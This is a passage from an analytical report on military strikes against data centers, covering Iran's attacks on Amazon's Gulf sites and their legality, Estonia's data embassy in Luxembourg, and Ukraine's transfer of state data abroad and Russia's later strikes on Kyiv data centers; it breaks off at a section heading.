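Iran has given two explanations for the strikes. In March its Fars News Agency reported that Iran had struck the Bahrain site "to identify the role" of such centers in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. This explanation is odd because a drone strike is a poor way to find out what is on a server. In April the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the branch of the Iranian armed forces that controls most of its missiles, described the new strike on Bahrain as revenge. Ynet's *Iran claims strike on Amazon data center in Bahrain, threatens more attacks* reports that the Guards said they had warned of attacks on American technology companies if "assassinations" of Iranians continued. China Daily's *Iran says it hit Amazon's cloud computing center in Bahrain* (2026) adds that the Guards called this their first action against "espionage" firms,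 which is hard to reconcile with the claim that they had targeted the same company in March.

The Guards said they had destroyed the Bahrain center and later claimed to have done so with cruise missiles. Nobody had confirmed the later claim when *Iran Reports "Destruction" of AWS Data Center in Bahrain* was published.

Amazon works for the American military as one of four companies that share the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, the Pentagon's main cloud contract. The Royal United Services Institute, a British defense think tank, notes in *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* that Amazon hosts Maven, an American system that helps commanders select targets. Fortune reports that the military also runs Anthropic's Claude model on Amazon's cloud for some intelligence work.

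Klaudia Klonowska and Michael Schmitt, in Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, found no public report of American military work in the three buildings that Iran damaged. American rules generally require contractors to keep military data inside the United States or on American bases, unless an official authorizes another location. If American forces did use the Gulf sites, Klonowska and Schmitt think they more likely ran AI there than stored data, because AI systems used in combat respond faster when the computers are nearby. The UAE's or Bahrain's own forces may also have been customers. Iran has published no evidence for its claim, and Amazon declined to comment on it.

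### When an armed force may attack a data center

The law of armed conflict divides objects into civilian objects, which nobody may attack, and military objectives. The accepted definition is in Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I, a treaty of 1977 that extends the Geneva Conventions. Iran, Israel and the United States are not parties to it, but the definition binds them as customary law, and the Pentagon's own manual uses the same wording. An object is a military objective if it passes both parts of a test:

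- By its nature, location, purpose or use, it makes an effective contribution to military action.
- Destroying, capturing or neutralizing it would, in the circumstances at the time, offer a definite military advantage.

"Purpose" here means intended future use. If there is doubt, the prevailing view is that the attacker must presume the object to be civilian.

Suppose an army rents one of a data center's ten halls to run software that chooses targets, while the other nine serve banks, shops and a hospital. Choosing targets is plainly an effective contribution to military action. The contribution must come from the building itself, so a contract between the army and the cloud company would not be enough to show it. The legal test concerns present and future use, so it would also not be enough that the software was trained there last year.

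The advantage must also be definite, which rules out bombing the building on a guess. If the army keeps a second copy of the software elsewhere, destroying the building still brings a smaller advantage.

The attacker must then consider proportionality. An attack is unlawful if the expected harm to civilians and civilian objects would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. For a dual-use building, the result depends heavily on what counts as civilian harm, and states disagree about this. The United States and Israel hold that the whole building becomes a military objective once the army uses part of it, at least if nobody can hit one part without damaging the rest. Damage to the nine civilian halls would then not count. The International Committee of the Red Cross holds that an attacker must count it. On that view, the attack is harder to justify if the army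 has good backups, because the attacker would damage nine halls of civilian servers for only a slight military advantage.

Both views require the attacker to count foreseeable indirect harm, such as the deaths of patients when a hospital loses its records, but not inconvenience. It is unsettled whether a loss of service counts when it causes no physical damage. This could matter a great deal for data centers, because an attacker could take the bank offline by destroying the transformers outside our ten halls while leaving every server intact.

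### Where the lawyers disagree

Luke Moffet and Alannah Travers of Queen's University Belfast give the harshest assessment of Iran's strikes, concluding in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) that they were likely war crimes. They see no public evidence that the data centers were used for military work. Even if they were, they argue, a drone cannot single out the military servers in a shared building, so an attack might well be indiscriminate. They also report that American and Israeli forces bombed at least two data centers in Tehran on March 5. They warn that those strikes may also have been unlawful, but say they have too little information to decide.

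Klonowska and Schmitt are more cautious. They write that the strikes were unlawful attacks on civilian objects if the sites did no military work and were not about to. If the sites did such work or were about to, they were lawful targets in principle, but the legality of the strikes would also depend on what Iran knew and what harm it expected. There is too little public information to judge either.

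Two other scholars interviewed by The Intercept (2026) stress how much military contracts can change a building's legal status. Ioannis Kalpouzos, a visiting professor at Harvard, considers a center that supports the Pentagon's cloud contract a legitimate target. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz of the Asser Institute in The Hague agrees that, on the dominant view, military use can make an entire shared building a military objective. He adds that even the cloud company may not know exactly what its customers are doing there, which makes it hard for an attacker to fulfill its duty to check. SMEX, a digital rights group, says data centers should not be lawful targets at all, but wants operators and governments to take precautions to keep them from becoming lawful targets.

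Much of this disagreement is about facts. If Iran proved that one of the buildings had been running Maven, Klonowska and Schmitt would presumably accept that it was a military objective, while Moffet and Travers would still object that the strike could not spare the civilian servers. On the public evidence, Iran's case is weak. The law presumes that a building is civilian when there is doubt, and an attacker who says it struck a building to learn its purpose is admitting doubt. Revenge for assassinations is also a weak justification, because it does not identify any military advantage.

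The United States has treated power stations that serve both civilians and the military as military targets, which makes it harder for Washington to argue that a shared data center is not one. Hathaway, Khan and Revkin, in an article for the *Yale Law Journal*, trace the modern practice of attacking such dual-use objects to the 1991 Gulf War, when an American-led coalition bombed Iraq's power grid and bridges. They argue that the United States has since played a critical part in widening the practice.

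The law also requires defending governments to take feasible precautions to protect civilians from attack. Both pairs of authors say that one such precaution is to separate military computing from civilian computing. Klonowska and Schmitt give the example of South Korea, which built a separate data center for its defense ministry, and suggest that armies that must share a building should at least not share it with hospitals and banks. A government could adopt that rule fairly cheaply for new buildings. Applying it to commercial clouds that already serve armies would be much harder, because the armies chose those clouds for their huge shared capacity.

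### The threat to Stargate UAE

Iran's list of targets soon grew. On March 11 the Tasnim News Agency, which has close ties to the Guards, listed dozens of sites in the region belonging to Microsoft, Google and other companies. Iran later named 18 technology companies as targets, including Nvidia, Oracle, Cisco and G42, according to W.Media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain*. Those four companies are partners in Stargate UAE, the first phase of the 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi.

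In April the Iranian armed forces released a video threatening Stargate UAE. It showed a map of the supposed site with the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." The location was not public at the time, but two people later confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran attacked during the war. Air defenses at the base may give the campus some protection. But the base is also one of the first places Iran would attack, and even a missile that misses its target can do damage nearby, as the near miss in Bahrain had shown.

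Reuters reported in September that the UAE was quietly revising its plans. Its story, published by The Straits Times as *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), relies on six people, including an American official, a Western diplomat and industry executives. The original plan was for one campus of 26 square kilometers. According to four of the six, the project will now probably consist of data centers spread across the country. The first phase, a $30 billion cluster of 1 gigawatt, would stay where it is, with some added protection. Officials were considering several measures:

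- building some of the data centers underground
- putting the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains in the north and east
- adding interceptors against drones and missiles, and equipment to jam their signals
- using blast-resistant concrete and installing more backup power and cooling

Reuters could not establish how close the plan was to being final or what it would cost. G42 replied that work on the campus was progressing as planned and that it continuously reviewed the details to meet security standards. G42's reply is consistent with the reported plan, since the company could keep building its first gigawatt on schedule while officials revise the plans for the other four.

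Spreading the sites out would limit what Iran could destroy with one salvo. If the UAE divided five gigawatts equally among ten sites, a strike that destroyed one of them would eliminate 10% of its capacity. But every site would need its own air defenses, and interceptors are scarce in a long war. Dispersal works best when the attacker has few weapons, but Iran fired hundreds in the first days. Dispersal also makes it harder to train one large model across the whole system. This is less of a problem for running finished models, which can serve users from many places at once.

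The UAE's mountains are in Ras Al Khaimah and Fujairah, which are closer to Iran than Abu Dhabi is, so a data center built inside them would have to rely on the rock for protection. Rock protects servers well, but an underground site that draws hundreds of megawatts also needs a power supply, and it needs cooling equipment or large vents on the surface to release heat. Iran could target these. Such an attack would probably stop the computing but leave the data intact, a much better result than Amazon's customers had in az2.

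Storing military data in a mountain vault would also separate it from civilian servers, as the lawyers recommend. This would help the civilian sites only if Iran knew about the separation and believed it was real.

### Tenants and insurers

OpenAI was to be the campus's first tenant and planned eventually to take 20% of the capacity, or about one gigawatt. In September 2026 it had still not signed a lease, according to people who spoke to the Wall Street Journal for *The Gulf's AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026), which describes the deal as apparently stalled. OpenAI did not comment on the lease, but it told Reuters that it was making "good progress" on infrastructure with the UAE. Companies delay leases for many reasons, including price, but waiting also leaves OpenAI free to put its chips somewhere else, an option that became more valuable after Iran's strikes in March.

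Insurance adds to the cost of placing a data center near a rival state. Ordinary property insurance excludes war because a war can destroy many insured buildings in one week, the same problem of correlated loss that Amazon's zones had. Owners who want protection must buy separate war or political-violence cover, and insurers can raise the price or decline to renew it when a region becomes dangerous. Unlike a shipowner, who can send the ship elsewhere, the owner of a data center cannot respond by moving it.

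Insuring the $30 billion first phase in full would cost $300 million a year at a premium of 1%, a rate chosen only for illustration. If no insurer will offer that much cover, the owners, their lenders or a government must carry the risk. The UAE can afford to, and might reasonably treat the risk as a cost of its industrial policy, but a smaller or poorer host could not. Insurance also pays only to replace servers, so it would not have restored the data that Amazon's customers lost.

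### Cables through the Gulf

Even data centers that escape attack depend on undersea cables to reach users abroad. These cables carry most international traffic to and from the Gulf, and many pass through the Strait of Hormuz, which Iran borders, or the Red Sea, where Iran's Houthi allies have attacked ships. In February 2024 a Houthi missile crippled the cargo ship *Rubymar*, and the drifting ship's anchor probably cut three cables in the Red Sea. Repairs took months, partly because repair ships need permission and safe waters. In September 2025 more cable cuts near Jeddah slowed internet traffic in the UAE and forced Microsoft to reroute some of its cloud traffic.

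Gulf countries differ in their exposure to cable cuts. Cables can reach the UAE at Fujairah, on the coast outside the Strait of Hormuz, and continue overland. Bahrain, Qatar and Kuwait have no coast outside the strait, so their traffic must pass through it or cross a neighbor's territory. Cuts to several cables would probably slow a country's internet traffic before they isolated it, because operators can reroute.

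Customers depended on these cables when Amazon told them in March to copy everything to another continent. An attacker that cut the cables a day before striking the data centers could stop customers from copying out data they would otherwise have saved. The danger to AI is smaller in one respect, because a chatbot's answers are short text that needs little capacity, but an AI company still loses revenue if customers can't reach its model.

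### Whether American compute made the Gulf a target

The Gulf states may have put themselves in danger by hosting American computers, which would be entrapment in the wide sense. Iran's statements and the pattern of the attacks both support this reading. Moffet and Travers count 23 data centers in Dubai alone, yet as of March 20 only Amazon's sites were known to have been attacked anywhere in the Gulf. Iran's target lists also consisted mostly of American companies and their partners.

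The argument is weaker as an explanation of why Iran attacked the Gulf states at all. They hosted American bases long before they hosted American AI, and Iran fired at those bases, and at oil facilities, in the same war. Bahrain would have hosted the Fifth Fleet even without an American data center. The strikes also damaged older data centers rather than the new AI projects. Amazon opened its Bahrain region in 2019 and its UAE region in 2022, years before the chip agreement, and they mainly served ordinary businesses. Once Iran had decided to attack, American ownership probably influenced which buildings it hit. That is still a serious drawback for the host, because the buildings held its banks' records.

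The analyst Mohammed Soliman offers another reading, arguing that Iran's attacks failed to end the Gulf states' AI plans. So far he is right about the UAE, which kept building, chose to protect its campus, and in July won easier access to American chips. Under threat, it moved closer to the United States, its protector, as Walt's theory would predict. Amazon, the company that suffered most, says it will stay.

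But most of this evidence comes from companies and governments with strong reasons to sound confident, and the first phase was already under construction when the war began, so it would have been hard to stop. The remaining four gigawatts are a better test, because the investors can still change their minds. The signs there are less encouraging. The main tenant had not signed, and officials were planning defenses that the original campus did not need. Bahrain's position is worse, with its only Amazon region offline for most of the year and no date for its return.

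Iran may also have had the more modest aim of inflicting financial losses on American companies over their government's war, rather than ending the Gulf's AI plans. If so, it succeeded with a few drones, each of which cost a tiny fraction of the building it hit. The UAE can bear the cost of building data centers underground, spreading them out and buying interceptors. A company choosing between Abu Dhabi and Texas has less reason to accept that cost, unless the UAE offers it cheap enough power or pays for the protection.

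## Estonia's backup of state data in Luxembourg

Estonia has a 294 km border with Russia and a government that works almost entirely online. Since 2019, Estonia has kept copies of its most important records in Luxembourg, about 1,600 km from Tallinn. The Estonian government calls this the world's first data embassy, meaning servers in a foreign country that stay under the legal control of the state that owns the data.

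### From the 2007 attacks to a copy abroad

In April 2007 the Estonian government moved a Soviet war memorial out of the center of Tallinn. Russia objected, and attackers then flooded Estonian banks, news sites and ministries with so much internet traffic that many stopped working. The attacks lasted 22 days, according to *L'Estonia ha un piano digitale per difendersi dalla Russia* (Cerulus and O'Regan, 2026). Estonia blamed Russia, which denied responsibility.

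A flood of traffic blocks access to data without destroying it, so copies abroad would have been only a partial remedy in 2007. They are more useful against an invasion, which Estonians began to fear more after Russia occupied Crimea in 2014. Taavi Kotka, then the government's chief information officer, spoke of "a very aggressive neighbor", according to DatacenterDynamics' *Estonia plans UK backup to protect government data from Russia*. Kotka wanted Estonia to remain a country even if it lost its territory. Estonia had a precedent. The Soviet Union annexed it in 1940 and ruled it until 1991, but most Western governments never recognized the annexation, and Estonian diplomats abroad continued to represent the old republic. Kotka's plan would also give a future government in exile the state's records.

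By then, many Estonian registers existed only in digital form, so they could not be rebuilt from paper. If an occupier reassigned houses to its supporters, a copy abroad would let a later government see who had owned them before. The copy would not prevent the reassignment or stop the occupier from reading the originals in Tallinn.

The Estonian government's view of Russia has since hardened. Cole (2026) reports in *NATO state drawing up doomsday plan after sealing border with Russia* that the government announced in November 2026 that it would close its road border with Russia, after blaming Russian military intelligence for an arson attack on a drone maker. But in September the foreign ministry had said it had no reason to think Moscow was preparing to open a major new front. The data embassy therefore protects against a major Russian attack that Estonia considers possible but not imminent.

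Estonia tried cheaper methods first. By 2018 officials were copying five of the ten most critical databases every three months and carrying the copies to Estonian embassies, according to ERR News' *National audit office identifies weaknesses in critical database care*. If the originals were destroyed, the latest copy would be about six weeks old on average. Nobody had tested whether a working system could be restored from these copies, and the databases' owners doubted that it could be done quickly. The other five databases might not have survived if an attacker had destroyed the data centers in Estonia.

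The government also ran a trial with Microsoft. Microsoft's *Diplomatic immunity for data* (2017) reports that Estonia could legally keep non-sensitive data, such as its published laws, in a commercial cloud. Estonia wanted stronger guarantees for its population register. Patrick Houtsch, the head of Luxembourg's government IT center, told Euronews (2019) that a commercial provider could not have matched the guarantees Luxembourg gave. Houtsch was promoting his own service, but a cloud company does have to obey the courts of its home country.

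### The agreement of 2017

The prime ministers of Estonia and Luxembourg signed the agreement on June 20, 2017. The Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi no. 7185* (2017), the bill that put the agreement before Luxembourg's parliament, contains the full text and the government's explanation.

Under Articles 1 and 2, Luxembourg leases Estonia a dedicated space in a data center, and Estonia owns the equipment inside. Article 3 makes the space inviolable, so no Luxembourg official, judge, soldier or police officer may enter without approval from Estonia's authorized representative, and no court may order a search or seizure. Luxembourg may presume approval in a fire or another emergency that requires immediate action. This exception could be important, since firefighters' water added to the damage at Amazon's sites in the Gulf.

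Article 5 gives the equipment and software licenses immunity from all legal process. A company that won a lawsuit against Estonia could not have the servers sold to pay the debt. Article 6 treats the stored data as Estonia's state archives, which are also exempt from search and seizure. Estonia may encrypt its communications, and Luxembourg may not censor them. If a disaster interrupts communications, Luxembourg must give the site the same priority as a foreign embassy.

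Article 4 of the agreement requires Luxembourg to take "all appropriate measures" to protect the site against intrusion and damage, which means giving it the same protection as Luxembourg gives itself. The government told parliament that this meant NATO's standards for physical security, which deal with locks, guards and alarms. The agreement does not oblige Luxembourg to provide air defense, or to compensate Estonia if a missile destroys the servers. Secrecy offers only a little protection. Estonia kept the address confidential, but DW's *World's first 'data embassy'* had named the town before the signing.

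Many of these protections come from the 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, which protects diplomatic missions such as embassies. But the Luxembourg government told parliament that the site is not legally an embassy and that the convention does not apply to it. A room of unattended servers is not obviously a diplomatic mission, so the two governments wrote the protections they wanted into a new treaty. The treaty gives no immunity to anyone who works at the site, so Luxembourg could arrest an Estonian technician even though it could not touch the servers. The fire exception also departs from the rule for embassies, which firefighters may not enter without the head of mission's consent, and is closer to the rule for consulates.

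Either country can end the agreement with 24 months' notice, which should give Estonia ample time in peacetime to find another host. Luxembourg may then hand over the data and equipment only to Estonia's authorized representative. If it cannot identify one, it must protect them like its own archives and give them only to a "legal representative" of Estonia. The drafters may well have been thinking of an occupation, in which a government installed by Russia and a government in exile could both ask for the servers. The agreement does not define the legal representative, so the outcome would probably depend on which government Luxembourg recognized. That would be a political decision, though the history of the 1940 annexation is encouraging for Estonia.

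### What would happen in a crisis

Suppose that missiles destroy the government's data centers in Tallinn, and an Estonian wants to prove that she owns her house.

Luxembourg has to have a recent copy of the land register, one of the ten databases that Estonia chose to back up there. The others are the land cadastre, the population register, the register of identity documents, the commercial register, the official gazette of laws, the court file system, the taxpayer and pension registers, and the Treasury's information system. Health records were not on the list. Estonia moved the first four in June 2019 and planned to move the other six by September, according to NBC News' *Data security meets diplomacy*.

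Estonia decides case by case how often to update each copy. Over this distance, synchronous replication, which Amazon uses between nearby zones, would add at least 16 milliseconds to every change and would stall whenever the connection failed. If Estonia copied the register once a night instead, it could lose the records of up to a day of property sales.

The copy must also be unaltered. e-Estonia's *data embassy*, the government's own description, mentions KSI Blockchain, a technology that keeps a short digital fingerprint of data. If somebody alters a record, it no longer matches its fingerprint, which exposes the tampering. The technology does not keep the record secret or restore the original.

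Someone in the Estonian government then has to order the switch to Luxembourg, and the agreement leaves this to Estonia. In 2018 the auditors found that only a working group's memo described who was responsible for what, and no law backed it. The Estonian Ministry of Justice and Digital Affairs' *National Cyber Resilience in the Age of AI* proposes to name the state's indispensable functions in law and rehearse a fallback for each, which suggests that some of this work is unfinished.

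The register also needs its software, the other systems it exchanges data with, and people who can repair it. e-Estonia describes the data embassy as able to run the most critical services. But in November 2026, Tõnu Grünberg told Cerulus and O'Regan that Estonia was still moving its systems to Luxembourg and other places in Europe. Grünberg helped design a new strategy to keep the state running under occupation. As part of this strategy, the government is building applications that can run on Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds as well as its own. The 2017 agreement covers only the space Luxembourg provides, so whatever Estonia runs on commercial servers elsewhere will depend on ordinary contracts and laws unless it negotiates more treaties.

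The homeowner must prove who she is. Estonians log in and sign documents with a secret digital key on an identity card or phone, and online services check with a central system that the key is still valid. If that system is down, the land register cannot verify her identity. A backup of the identity documents database does not solve this, because the checks require a live service.

Finally, she needs an internet connection. Estonia has several international cables and can switch traffic between them, according to the National Audit Office of Estonia, but the network inside the country must work too. In its January 2026 audit, *Functioning of critical services in the event of a data outage*, the office found that the government could run its crisis website from a cloud abroad, but people would still need a data connection to read it. In a complete outage, card payments and calls to the emergency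 number might fail. Public radio was the only national warning channel that would work without delays or problems.

An occupying army could cut Estonia's domestic network. The services hosted in Luxembourg would then be useful mainly to refugees, embassies and a government in exile.

### Why Luxembourg

Estonia had earlier negotiated with Britain about hosting a backup. Shared membership of the EU and NATO only partly explains the choice of Luxembourg, since 21 countries besides Estonia belonged to both in 2017, and several were at least as far from Russia as Luxembourg. Membership made the arrangement easier because personal data can move freely within the EU, EU law helps govern the agreement, and both countries already knew NATO's security standards.

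According to e-Estonia, Luxembourg stood out for its facilities and its willingness to try something new. It had 23 high-tech data centers, most of them less than ten years old, and already stored data for NATO and the EU. The data center that houses Estonia's servers has the highest reliability rating. Luxembourg also wanted the arrangement, which its government presented to parliament as part of a strategy to make the country a center of digital trust. These accounts come from two governments that have reason to praise each other, but nothing in them suggests that price was decisive. Euronews put the cost at €200,000 to €300,000 a year, or roughly 15 to 23 cents per Estonian.

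Luxembourg also has little power over Estonia. Estonia relies on the United States and other large NATO members for its defense, and storing the data in Luxembourg avoids relying on them for backup as well. Estonia's new plan weakens this separation by making more use of American cloud companies.

### Later agreements and exposed hosts

Monaco made its own agreement with Luxembourg in 2021, though it has no hostile neighbor. Monaco covers about two square kilometers, so a single earthquake could destroy every data center in the country.

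Bahrain passed a law in 2018 to attract foreign data. When customers from designated countries store data in Bahrain, the data stays subject to the law of their own country, whose courts can give orders to the cloud company. Bahrain's law is broader than Estonia's agreement with Luxembourg because it covers private customers, but Bahrain can amend its law alone, while Luxembourg needs Estonia's consent to change the agreement.

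Saudi Arabia's draft Global AI Hub Law, published in April 2025, would allow several versions of this arrangement. A foreign government could run its own data center there under an agreement with the Saudi government, much as Estonia does in Luxembourg. Companies could also host customers' data under foreign law.

These laws protect data from the host's courts and police but not from attack by the host's enemies, as the loss of Amazon's Bahrain region showed. An exposed host can still be useful to a country that faces different threats. Kuwait would gain little from a backup in Bahrain, because Iran threatens both. If Estonia kept a backup there, a strike on Bahrain would destroy only a spare copy, and Estonia could make another from the originals in Tallinn.

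Luxembourg is a good but imperfect host for Estonia's data. Both countries are in NATO, so a Russian invasion of Estonia could put Luxembourg at war too. Kaliningrad, the Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania, is about 1,100 km from Luxembourg. Long-range drones could cover that distance, though they would have to get past Polish and German defenses. A neutral country such as Switzerland would be less likely to be drawn into the war, but it might be more willing to consider Russian demands for the data. Estonia can reduce both risks by keeping copies in several countries, as it now plans to do.

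Estonia must also trust its host's competence. According to Chronicle.lu's *Investigation confirms malware accessed personal information on government system* (2026), the Luxembourg government was dealing in March 2026 with malware on a phone and tablet system run by its IT center, which also administers the agreement with Estonia. The incident shows that a well-meaning host can be hacked, although the affected system was not the data embassy. Encryption helps if Estonia keeps the keys elsewhere, and not only in Tallinn, where they might be destroyed along with the original data. It helps less once the servers run live services, because they generally have to decrypt data to process it.

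### Records and computing power

State records are easy to back up because they are small. Ten terabytes take a little over two hours to copy on a line that carries 10 gigabits per second. A trained AI model is also small enough to back up easily. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes.

Copying files does not replace the chips needed to run the model for a whole country. A government that lost a 20-megawatt AI data center would need up to 200 racks, or 14,400 chips, somewhere else. It could keep a spare data center mostly idle, pay an ally in advance for priority, or try to rent capacity after the attack, when other victims might be bidding for it too. Each option would cost far more than €300,000 a year.

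Britain and Norway have begun to discuss this problem. In the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), they agreed to explore commercial hosting of "national compute assets and public workloads", which Cerulus and O'Regan describe as a step toward digital embassies in both countries. The statement does not use that term, bind either government, or specify who would get the chips first if both needed them.

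## Ukraine's transfer of state data to allied countries

Ukraine started to move its data abroad in the week of Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, whereas Estonia had signed its treaty in peacetime and taken two years to copy the first registers to Luxembourg. The Ukrainian government's buildings were within range of missiles and artillery. Yet a week before the invasion, eight years after Russia occupied Crimea, the government still ran entirely on servers in those buildings, according to Microsoft's *Defending Ukraine* (2022), a report on the first four months of the war.

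### When the law changed

Ukraine used to require that certain government data be kept in the country. Amazon, Microsoft and Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's minister of digital transformation, all say that parliament passed a law on February 17, 2022, a week before the invasion, allowing the data to be moved abroad. Fedorov repeated this in 2025, according to dev.ua's *The government supported a resolution on regulating cloud services* (2025).

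The text of the law supports only a small part of this account. The bill had been before parliament since December 2019, according to the European Business Association's *EBA welcomes the adoption of the Law on Cloud Services* (2022), and it mainly set general rules for how the state buys cloud services. Article 11 of the law, the Verkhovna Rada's *Про хмарні послуги* ("On Cloud Services"), forbade state bodies from using data centers abroad to process state secrets, official-use information or registers created by law. Ukraine most needed to save the registers. The law allowed other government data to be moved abroad, but it did not take effect until six months after publication, on September 16, 2022, according to the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine's *Аналіз регуляторного впливу до проекту постанови Кабінету Міністрів України*, an analysis of later cloud rules.

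On March 12, after the invasion, the cabinet let state and local authorities put their systems in foreign clouds, as Transparency International Ukraine's *Backup copies of public registers are allowed to be located abroad* reports. Three days later parliament passed a law amending the rules on state information systems, the Verkhovna Rada's *Про внесення змін до деяких законів України щодо забезпечення функціонування інформаційно-комунікаційних систем*. It let authorities run registers and keep backups abroad during martial law and for six months afterward. They could also send encrypted copies to Ukrainian embassies. The law ruled out Russia, occupied territory, countries under Ukrainian sanctions, and any country in a customs or military union with them, such as Belarus or Armenia. Parliament's newspaper did not publish the law until June 30, so the government had to rely on the cabinet's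 resolution until then.

Amazon's first storage devices had reached Ukraine by February 27, so officials probably began the transfer before they had clear authority to send registers abroad. A government could reasonably overlook that under bombardment, but one that still has time would do better to change its law first. Ukraine's parliament took more than two years to pass its cloud bill in peacetime, and the bill still kept the registers in the country.

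### How the data left the country

On the day of the invasion, Amazon staff met Ukrainian officials for lunch at the Ukrainian embassy in London. They listed on paper what to save first, including the population register, tax payments and education records, according to The Stack. Amazon then sent three Snowballs, rugged devices for storing and moving large amounts of data, from Dublin to Poland. The devices arrived in Kraków on Saturday morning and crossed into Ukraine that night, according to Amazon's *Safeguarding Ukraine’s data to preserve its present and build its future*.

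Carrying data by road is often quicker than sending it over a network. Amazon eventually moved more than 10 petabytes, which would take about three months to send over a 10-gigabit-per-second line. Amazon has not said how much of the data went by road.

Much of this data came from outside the government. By April 2023 Amazon said it had helped 42 government authorities, 24 universities, a large online school and dozens of companies. PrivatBank, which serves 40% of Ukrainians, moved 4 petabytes of client data and 270 applications off 3,500 servers in less than 45 days. If the bank sent everything over the network, it must have averaged at least 8 gigabits per second.

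In a parallel effort, Microsoft worked with Ukraine's digital ministry and more than 90 digital officers across the government to move many of the central government's most important systems within ten weeks. By June 2022, the effort included 20 ministries and more than 100 state agencies and state-owned companies. Microsoft committed $107 million in free services.

Neither company's account names the sites that received the data, though Microsoft's mentions data centers across Europe. A rule for financial markets gives some idea of which governments Ukraine trusted. In July 2022, its securities regulator let certain market institutions use clouds in the European Union, Britain, the United States and Canada, according to the American Chamber of Commerce in Ukraine's *Ukraine Capital Market Transactions Can Now Be Conducted in the Cloud*.

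Most of these countries belong to NATO, and Ukraine does not. Russia could fire a missile at a government server in Kyiv without risking war with the alliance, but not at one in Germany. Moving Ukraine's records abroad therefore gave them some extended deterrence that its territory lacked. The risk of war with NATO does not deter hackers, however. During the first four months of the war, Microsoft detected Russian attempts to break into 128 organizations in 42 countries outside Ukraine, and 29% of the attempts succeeded.

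### What Russia hit in the first weeks

On February 23, before its troops crossed the border, Russia attacked Ukrainian computers with Foxblade, a "wiper" that destroys the software and data on the machines it infects. By June it had aimed several waves of wiper attacks at 48 Ukrainian agencies and companies. Russia also hit a government data center in an early cruise missile attack.

Microsoft argues that these attacks did little to stop the government from working, partly because it had moved its data to the cloud. This is plausible for the wipers because they targeted servers on government premises, although Microsoft gives much of the credit to better cyber defenses. The claim is harder to judge for the missile because Microsoft does not name the data center, date the strike or describe what was on the servers. The transfer took up to ten weeks, so if the missile struck in the first days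 of the war, much of the government's data was probably still in Ukraine.

Both companies have a commercial interest in their accounts of the transfer. C4ISRNET's *How the cloud saved Ukraine’s data from Russian attacks* notes that Microsoft competes with Amazon and others to sell cloud services to governments. In its report, Microsoft also uses Ukraine to argue against "sovereign" data centers, which governments control and keep inside their own borders. Such data centers would take business from Microsoft.

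Microsoft's and Amazon's figures are also inconsistent. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said that 16 of 17 ministries had moved "within days", according to TechRadar's *Microsoft says Ukraine conflict is 'the first hybrid war'*, but the company's report gives ten weeks and 20 ministries. Amazon first counted 27 ministries, according to Ukrinform's *Amazon helps Ukraine move 10 petabytes of data to cloud*, and later 42 "authorities", but its figure for the amount of data stayed at 10 petabytes. The companies were probably counting different things, so the totals are best read as rough.

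Ukraine almost certainly transferred state data on a large scale. Fedorov said in 2025 that more than 100 state registers and other systems were in the cloud. Lawfare, an American publication on national security, calls technology executives' early decisions to help defend Ukraine "pivotal".

### The strikes on Kyiv's data centers in 2026

In September 2026 Russia began a campaign against the data centers and internet providers that remained in Ukraine. Most of the known targets were in Kyiv, several of them in ordinary office buildings. The table is based on two 2026 articles from The New Voice of Ukraine, *Russia intensifies strikes on Ukraine’s digital infrastructure* and *Overnight Russian missile strike destroys major telecom data center*, and on Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026).

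| Date in 2026 | Company affected | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| September 23 | UTELS and Pavutyna, internet providers | About 100,000 households had internet problems |
| September 23 | Crazy Network, internet provider | Customers in and around Kyiv, Vinnytsia and Khmelnytskyi temporarily lost service |
| September 24 | CityHost.UA and MiroHost, hosting companies | Damage to CityHost's equipment; destruction of the data center that housed MiroHost's |
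| September 25 | Datagroup, telecom company | Damage to a data center; services ran from backup sites |
| September 25 or 26 | Cosmonova, data center operator | Shutdown; several television channels went off the air |
| October 19 | Datagroup | Destruction of a data center beyond repair; services ran from backup sites |

The September 25 strike killed four people, and rescuers found three of them in the parking lot, according to TechSpot's *Russia targets Ukraine's data centers as attacks disrupt internet access* (2026). Small data centers in office buildings are harder to identify than a gigawatt campus, but a strike on one endangers everyone who works in the building or passes by.

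Russia used a ballistic missile on October 19. According to *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, Russia was taking advantage of a shortage of American Patriot interceptors, which arose because the United States had used much of the stock in its war with Iran. Ukraine kept its data on allies' servers, but it also relied on allies to defend the buildings in Kyiv, and that help was running short.

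Russia's defense ministry did not deny any of this. On September 26 it justified the strikes by claiming that the sites handled military intelligence for Ukraine's forces, Meduza reports. A day later it posted a picture of a drone with the caption "Digital detox" and the comment "Mandatory!" If a particular building did handle such intelligence, it could be a lawful target under the test that lawyers applied to Iran's strikes. But the post undercuts the ministry's justification. A digital detox is time away from phones, so the ministry was apparently pleased that civilians had lost their internet.

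The Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, thinks Russia's main aim in the strikes was economic. Russian offensives in 2026 had failed to reach their objectives and Ukraine had regained ground, so the institute believed the Kremlin was looking for other ways to win the war. Russia had already stepped up its attacks on ports, railways and warehouses, and the strikes on data centers fitted that pattern. MiroHost's founder, Oleksandr Olshanskyi, similarly thought the strikes were meant to disrupt business and spread panic. Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, accused Russia of trying to cut off the networks that carry air-raid alerts.

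The choice of targets supports the institute's explanation better than the ministry's. Household internet providers, web hosts and television are odd targets for an attacker looking for military intelligence. Oleksandr Fedienko, who heads a parliamentary subcommittee on cybersecurity, said the authorities had seen no sign of damage to military or government networks. But Ukrainian officials would have good reason to hide such damage, and Russia may have tried and failed to cause it.

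### What copies abroad could not replace

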